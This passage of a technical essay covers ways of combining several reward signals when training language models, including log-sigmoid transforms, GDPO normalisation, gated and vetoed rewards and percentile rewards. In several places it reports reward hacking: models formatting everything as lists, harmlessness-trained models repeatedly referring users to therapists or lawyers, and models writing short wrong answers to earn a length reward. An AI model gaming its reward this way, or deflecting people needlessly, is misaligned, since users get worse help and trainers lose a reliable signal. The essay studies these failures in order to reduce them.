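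The reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal rewards, and that they have a 95 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer when the rewards differ by 3. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave these predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

The curve follows in four steps.

1. Choose a reference answer for each prompt, with reward r_ref, and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. The chance that an answer is good is then σ(r − r_ref).
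2. Aim for a model that writes what the original model would write if it kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's new probability should be proportional to its old probability times its chance of being good.
3. The training software maximises the average of some utility u, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength 1, the best result makes each answer's probability proportional to its old probability times e^u.
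4. The two agree if e^u equals the chance of being good, so

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

| r − r_ref | Chance of being good | u | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | −6.00 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 4.7% | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95.3% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The slope of the curve is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the chance that the answer is not good. The curve is almost a straight line far below the reference and flattens towards a ceiling of 0 above it.

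The ceiling removes most of the incentive to improve answers that are already good. Suppose one answer has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculate that training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the bounded reward u multiplies them by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart, so the larger shift would mostly reinforce its errors.

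### Good on every count

The logarithm matters when there are several rewards. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements are independent, that product is the probability that an answer is good on both counts. The two answers below have the same raw total when rewards are measured from the reference.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Sum of u | Chance of being good on both |
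|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 25% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3.10 | 4.5% |

Training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the other answer by 5.5, while training on the raw sum leaves them unchanged.

The ceiling also means that if an answer starts level with both references, no gain in helpfulness can make up for a fall of more than 1.1 points in harmlessness. A fall of 1.1 points cuts the chance of being harmless from 50 to 25 per cent, and raising the chance of being helpful from 50 to 100 per cent would only restore the product of the two to its original value.

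Independence is a strong assumption, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If two rewards measure nearly the same thing, such as politeness and friendliness, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being good on each may have almost a 50 per cent chance of being good on both. The sum would correspond to a 25 per cent chance, because it counts the same fault twice.

### Taking the reference from the model's own answers

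The reference is the anchor of this scale. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is about as harmless as an answer gets. A refusal is no standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the baseline model, the version that existed before this stage of training. They fitted a normal distribution to the rewards and set the reference at the 85th percentile. Two further models learned to predict the mean and standard deviation for each prompt, so the reference for any prompt is

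r_ref = mean + s × standard deviation,

with s at about 1 for the 85th percentile.

This is a form of fixed scaling with a separate anchor for every prompt. The anchors don't change during training because the baseline model is frozen.

As in the first section, an anchor also acts as a weight. Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights and adjust the references instead. Raising the helpfulness reference by one point increases the slope at the old reference from 0.5 to 0.73, so training gives more weight to helpfulness. In one experiment combining the two rewards, they used the baseline's median as the reference for both. In the other, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the ordinary weighted sum had worked best with 60 per cent of the weight on helpfulness.

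### Neither half worked alone

Wang and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and two sets of conversations collected by Anthropic, each with more than 40,000 human choices. When they trained with one reward at a time, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the original model that they tested, as judged by two larger models.

The transformed reward also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of improving. Models trained on raw helpfulness rewards tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness rewards repeatedly told people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both tendencies were much weaker with the transformed reward, which also led to fewer answers with very low or very high rewards.

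In the combined test, an answer counted as a win if it beat the baseline's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums. It also did better when the researchers skipped training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 baseline answers. Picking from the baseline's answers leaves little room for reward hacking, so the gain probably comes from favouring balanced answers.

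Wang and colleagues then tested the two parts of the transformation separately, for helpfulness only. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the curve alone, with a reference of zero for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw reward. Each prompt's zero is arbitrary, so a fixed reference may lie far above the rewards of all the answers to one prompt, where the curve is straight and has no effect, and far below those for another, where the curve is flat and the model can't learn which answers are better.

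One of the two judges is slightly biased towards the method, because it learned from the same human choices as the reward models and, for helpfulness, counted a win as beating the 85th percentile, the same reference point used in training. But the other judge, which simply compared pairs of answers, also preferred the transformed reward.

### Steeper curves and changes of scale

Experiments published in 2022 used curves that punish losses far more. The researchers trained simple simulated agents in small grid worlds, where an agent had one reward for finishing a task and another for avoiding side effects such as dropped bottles. The most successful curve was

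f(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses.

A gain of 3 scores 1.4 and a loss of 3 scores −19. If someone measured the same quantities in units a tenth the size, the gain would score 3.4 and the loss about minus ten trillion. With a straight line, adjusting the weight can offset a change of unit, but this doesn't work for a curve like this one. The log-sigmoid curve is less sensitive to the choice of unit because people's choices fix the unit of its reward. If the reward model is accurate, a difference of 3 always means that people choose the higher-scoring response 95 per cent of the time.

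To test for this weakness, the researchers multiplied one reward or the other by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. They compared the curve with a method that first brings the side-effect reward up to a threshold and only then pursues the task. When they rescaled the side-effect reward, the curve did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. They had expected the curve to have its greatest advantage when the scale changed, and concluded that the evidence was mixed. In a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the curve did poorly even at the original scale.

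A ceiling on gains also has a drawback. In another world, agents balanced food, water and gold, and the researchers raised the value of gold sixteenfold. An agent whose curve had a ceiling spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 258 for an agent with the logarithmic curve, which keeps rising. The second agent gave up only a little food and water to do so. A bounded curve can therefore obscure a real sixteenfold increase in a benefit's value.

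### How different results can give the same signal

A more common approach is to rescale the rewards linearly. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The software adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the mean total for the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's z-score within the group, called the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

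Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that adding before scaling discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can pass or fail two tests worth one point each. GDPO scales each reward separately within the group and then adds them. (It also rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, a step the table leaves out.)

| Points of the two answers | Add, then scale (GRPO) | Scale, then add (GDPO) |
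|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 1, on different tests | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GRPO, an answer that passes both tests gets no stronger a training signal than one that passes a single test. GDPO doubles the signal for passing both. It does not help in the last row, where the two scaled rewards cancel. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives a non-zero signal in a similar case with three answers, where two pass only the first test and one passes only the second, but with equal weights the rewards cancel there too.

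*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them gives different trade-offs between rewards the same signal. But GDPO is still a weighted sum within each group, with each reward weighted by 1/(standard deviation). If the standard deviations are equal, it scores answers with rewards of (0, 0) and (3, −3) equally, just as the raw sum does. GDPO changes the exchange rate between rewards, but a gain on one can still fully offset a loss on another.

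### Measured gains

Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code. The table gives percentages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calls and a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the mathematics training, models were rewarded for correct answers and for keeping answers to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer.

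| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | **32.8** |
| Tool calls, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | **80.7** |
| AIME, accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME, answers too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | **0.2** |
| AIME, accuracy, length rewarded only if correct | 55.4 | 53.3 | **57.7** |
| AIME, answers too long, length rewarded only if correct | 85.6 | 29.2 | **12.3** |

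GDPO beats GRPO throughout the table. On four other sets of mathematics problems, the two methods' accuracy with the same model differed by at most 0.6 points under the ordinary length reward. When length was rewarded only if the answer was correct, GDPO was more accurate on all four, by 0.2 to 3 points. In the coding tests with two rewards, GDPO raised pass rates by 1 to 3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about the same, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs.

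Dropping the division by the standard deviation keeps the first two rows of the earlier example distinct, but in practice none of the model's tool calls had the correct format, and their accuracy was about the same as under GRPO.

In the ordinary AIME runs, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. Short answers are easy to produce, so the model learned to write them first, which made fewer of its answers correct. Halving the weight on length barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, because the length reward was so easy to earn that even a small one still affected training. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked much better, and raised GDPO's accuracy above its level before training.

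Later work has extended GDPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO improved both the look of generated images and their faithfulness to the prompt, whereas training on either reward alone made the other worse. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling accuracy and writing speed separately produced fewer tied signals and steadier training. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GDPO still spreads each reward evenly over the whole answer, and instead directs each reward to the words that earned it.

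Separate scaling cannot repair rewards that are poor guides. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without correct answers to check against. They rewarded a model for giving answers that agreed with each other and for being confident in them. When they added the two rewards before scaling, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on training as agreement. Scaling the rewards separately corrected this, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps unless they added a further safeguard against overconfidence.

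### Rewards with a veto

The length reward that counts only for correct answers works like a gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends gating rewards rather than reweighting them when a model exploits one of several rewards. Once the secondary rewards in the guide's own training depended on correctness, its model stopped earning more reward by getting worse. The guide adds that a model learns nothing from a gated reward if the gate is nearly always closed. A model that almost never solves its problems would first need easier ones or partial credit.

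A veto works the other way round, by withdrawing a reward when something goes wrong. *CARE* (2026) multiplies an answer's whole reward by zero if it breaks any of a set of rules against known exploits. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use a milder version for image generators. They scale three rewards separately, for general appeal, faithfulness to the prompt and compliance with its restrictions. If z is the scaled reward for appeal and a detector finds a known exploit, such as garbled text that nobody asked for, z becomes

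min(z, 0).

An image with an exploit loses any credit for appeal but keeps any penalty for poor appeal. There is no bonus for avoiding exploits. This is only a partial veto, because an image with an exploit can still get a good total if it scores high for faithfulness.

The researchers compared the veto with adding the detectors as another reward. The figures are the share of comparisons won against the original model, with two different reward models for appeal.

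| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Added as a reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

The veto clearly did better than the added reward, which gave the model a new target to exploit. But the veto did no better than using no detectors, and each version was run only once. Averaging the models from the first and third rows gave the best results, 0.660 and 0.626, because the two models tended to fail on different prompts.

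### Percentiles under a baseline model

Percentiles can also put unlike rewards on a common scale. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses F, the distribution of rewards among a baseline model's answers to a prompt. If an answer has reward r, F(r) is its percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. As in California's map, the percentiles of the baseline answers are spread evenly, whatever the original scale.

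This even spread simplifies the mathematics. To turn "old probability times e^u" into actual probabilities, the software must divide by the total over every possible answer, which is normally impossible to compute. If u is the percentile, the total is the integral of e^u from 0 to 1, or about 1.72, for every prompt and every reward model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses such percentiles in a training method that can learn from the reward of a single answer instead of a comparison between two.

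Percentiles are also closely related to Wang and colleagues' curve. Suppose we draw n baseline answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Ignoring ties, an answer's chance of being kept is proportional to its old probability times F(r)^(n − 1), where F(r) is its reward's percentile among baseline answers. For n = 2, this is what training would produce with u = log F(r). "Good" now means having a higher reward than a random baseline answer. The logarithm again matters when adding rewards, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying percentiles. Percentiles of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.0099 compared with 0.25.

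GOPO, a method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), keeps only the rank of each answer within the current group. The guide argues that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their rewards is trustworthy. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the size of the difference is meaningful, so a lead of 3 means a 95 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer. A developer can check this by asking people to compare pairs of answers that the reward model hasn't seen and that it scores 3 apart. If people choose the higher-scored answer far less than 95 per cent of the time, ranks are safer to use than differences.

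### Anchors that move during training

The baseline in these percentiles can stay fixed, as Wang and colleagues' references do. GDPO computes its anchors from the model's current answers, so they move as the model learns. For a pass-or-fail reward and a group of 16 answers, the weight of a pass, 1/(standard deviation), changes as follows.

| Answers that pass | Price of a pass |
|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 1.9 |
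| 12 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 15 of 16 | 4.0 |
| 16 of 16 | No effect |

As the model masters the test, each remaining failure counts for more relative to the other rewards, until no failures remain and the test reward stops counting. It also stops counting when every answer in a group is wrong. Hu and colleagues found that in such groups only speed counted, which encouraged fast, incorrect answers, so they discarded them.

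Rewards reach this stage at different times. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics training, nearly all answers met the length limit within about the first 100 of 500 steps. *SAW* (2026) found that correctness levelled off early in tool-call training while format was still changing. GDPO's final scaling across the batch adds another shift. A formula in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) implies that, if there is one reward and only a quarter of the groups still contain variation, this step doubles the signal from those groups. *SAW* and *Learn What's Left* both propose weights that change with the model's progress, which may help training but makes the trade-off at any given step even harder to reconstruct.

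Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound if nothing else changes. With only two answers, scaling keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. If the rewards also have equal weights, GDPO therefore just counts the rewards on which each answer scores higher, however small the difference.

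A developer could avoid these shifts by measuring the standard deviations once, on the baseline model's answers, and publishing them as an anchor version. But a fixed reference that was demanding at the start may be too easy later, when most answers lie on the flat part of the curve. The developer could then replace it with a dated new version, which would at least make the change visible.

### Equal variance is not equal importance

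Even if the anchors were fixed, equal standard deviations would not show how much each reward matters. Four invented answers to a tool-calling prompt, scored on the scales that Liu and colleagues used, illustrate this.

| Answer | Correctness (−3 to 3) | Format (0 or 1) | Add, then scale | Scale, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | **0.94** | 0.30 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | **1.25** |
| R | −1 | 1 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
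| S | −3 | 0 | −1.32 | −2.03 |

With raw rewards, a correct format is worth one point of correctness. After separate scaling it is worth 4.5, and R, a poor call in the right format, ranks above P, a perfect call in the wrong format. That order could be right if a badly formatted call never runs. But the 4.5 comes from the spread of these four answers and would change with another group.

When two correlated rewards measure the same quality, that quality gets double weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction that GDPO can apply in its final step. The correction multiplies every signal in the batch by the same factor, so it controls the size of the update but doesn't remove the double weight.

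### Very bad and worse

The log-sigmoid curve caps the reward for benefits but not the penalty for harms, because it takes the logarithm of the probability σ(r − r_ref). If developers used the probability itself as the reward, an answer 3 points below the reference would score 0.047 and one 6 points below would score 0.002. That difference is less than a twentieth of the scale, so training would only weakly favor the less harmful answer. With the logarithm, the two answers score −3.05 and −6.00.

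Percentiles have the same weakness, since every answer worse than the worst baseline answer scores zero. The veto in *CARE* does too, because a trivial breach of the rules and a serious one both reduce the reward to zero. The injury curve in the last section flattens in the same way.

A curve without a floor is also risky. If a reward model wrongly gives a harmless answer a harmlessness reward 20 points below the reference, no other reward can make up for it, and the exponential curve from the grid worlds would give the answer a penalty of almost 500 million. A floor limits the damage from such mistakes. It is best set below the worst harm that the reward model can measure reliably, so that the curve still separates harms the developers can tell apart.
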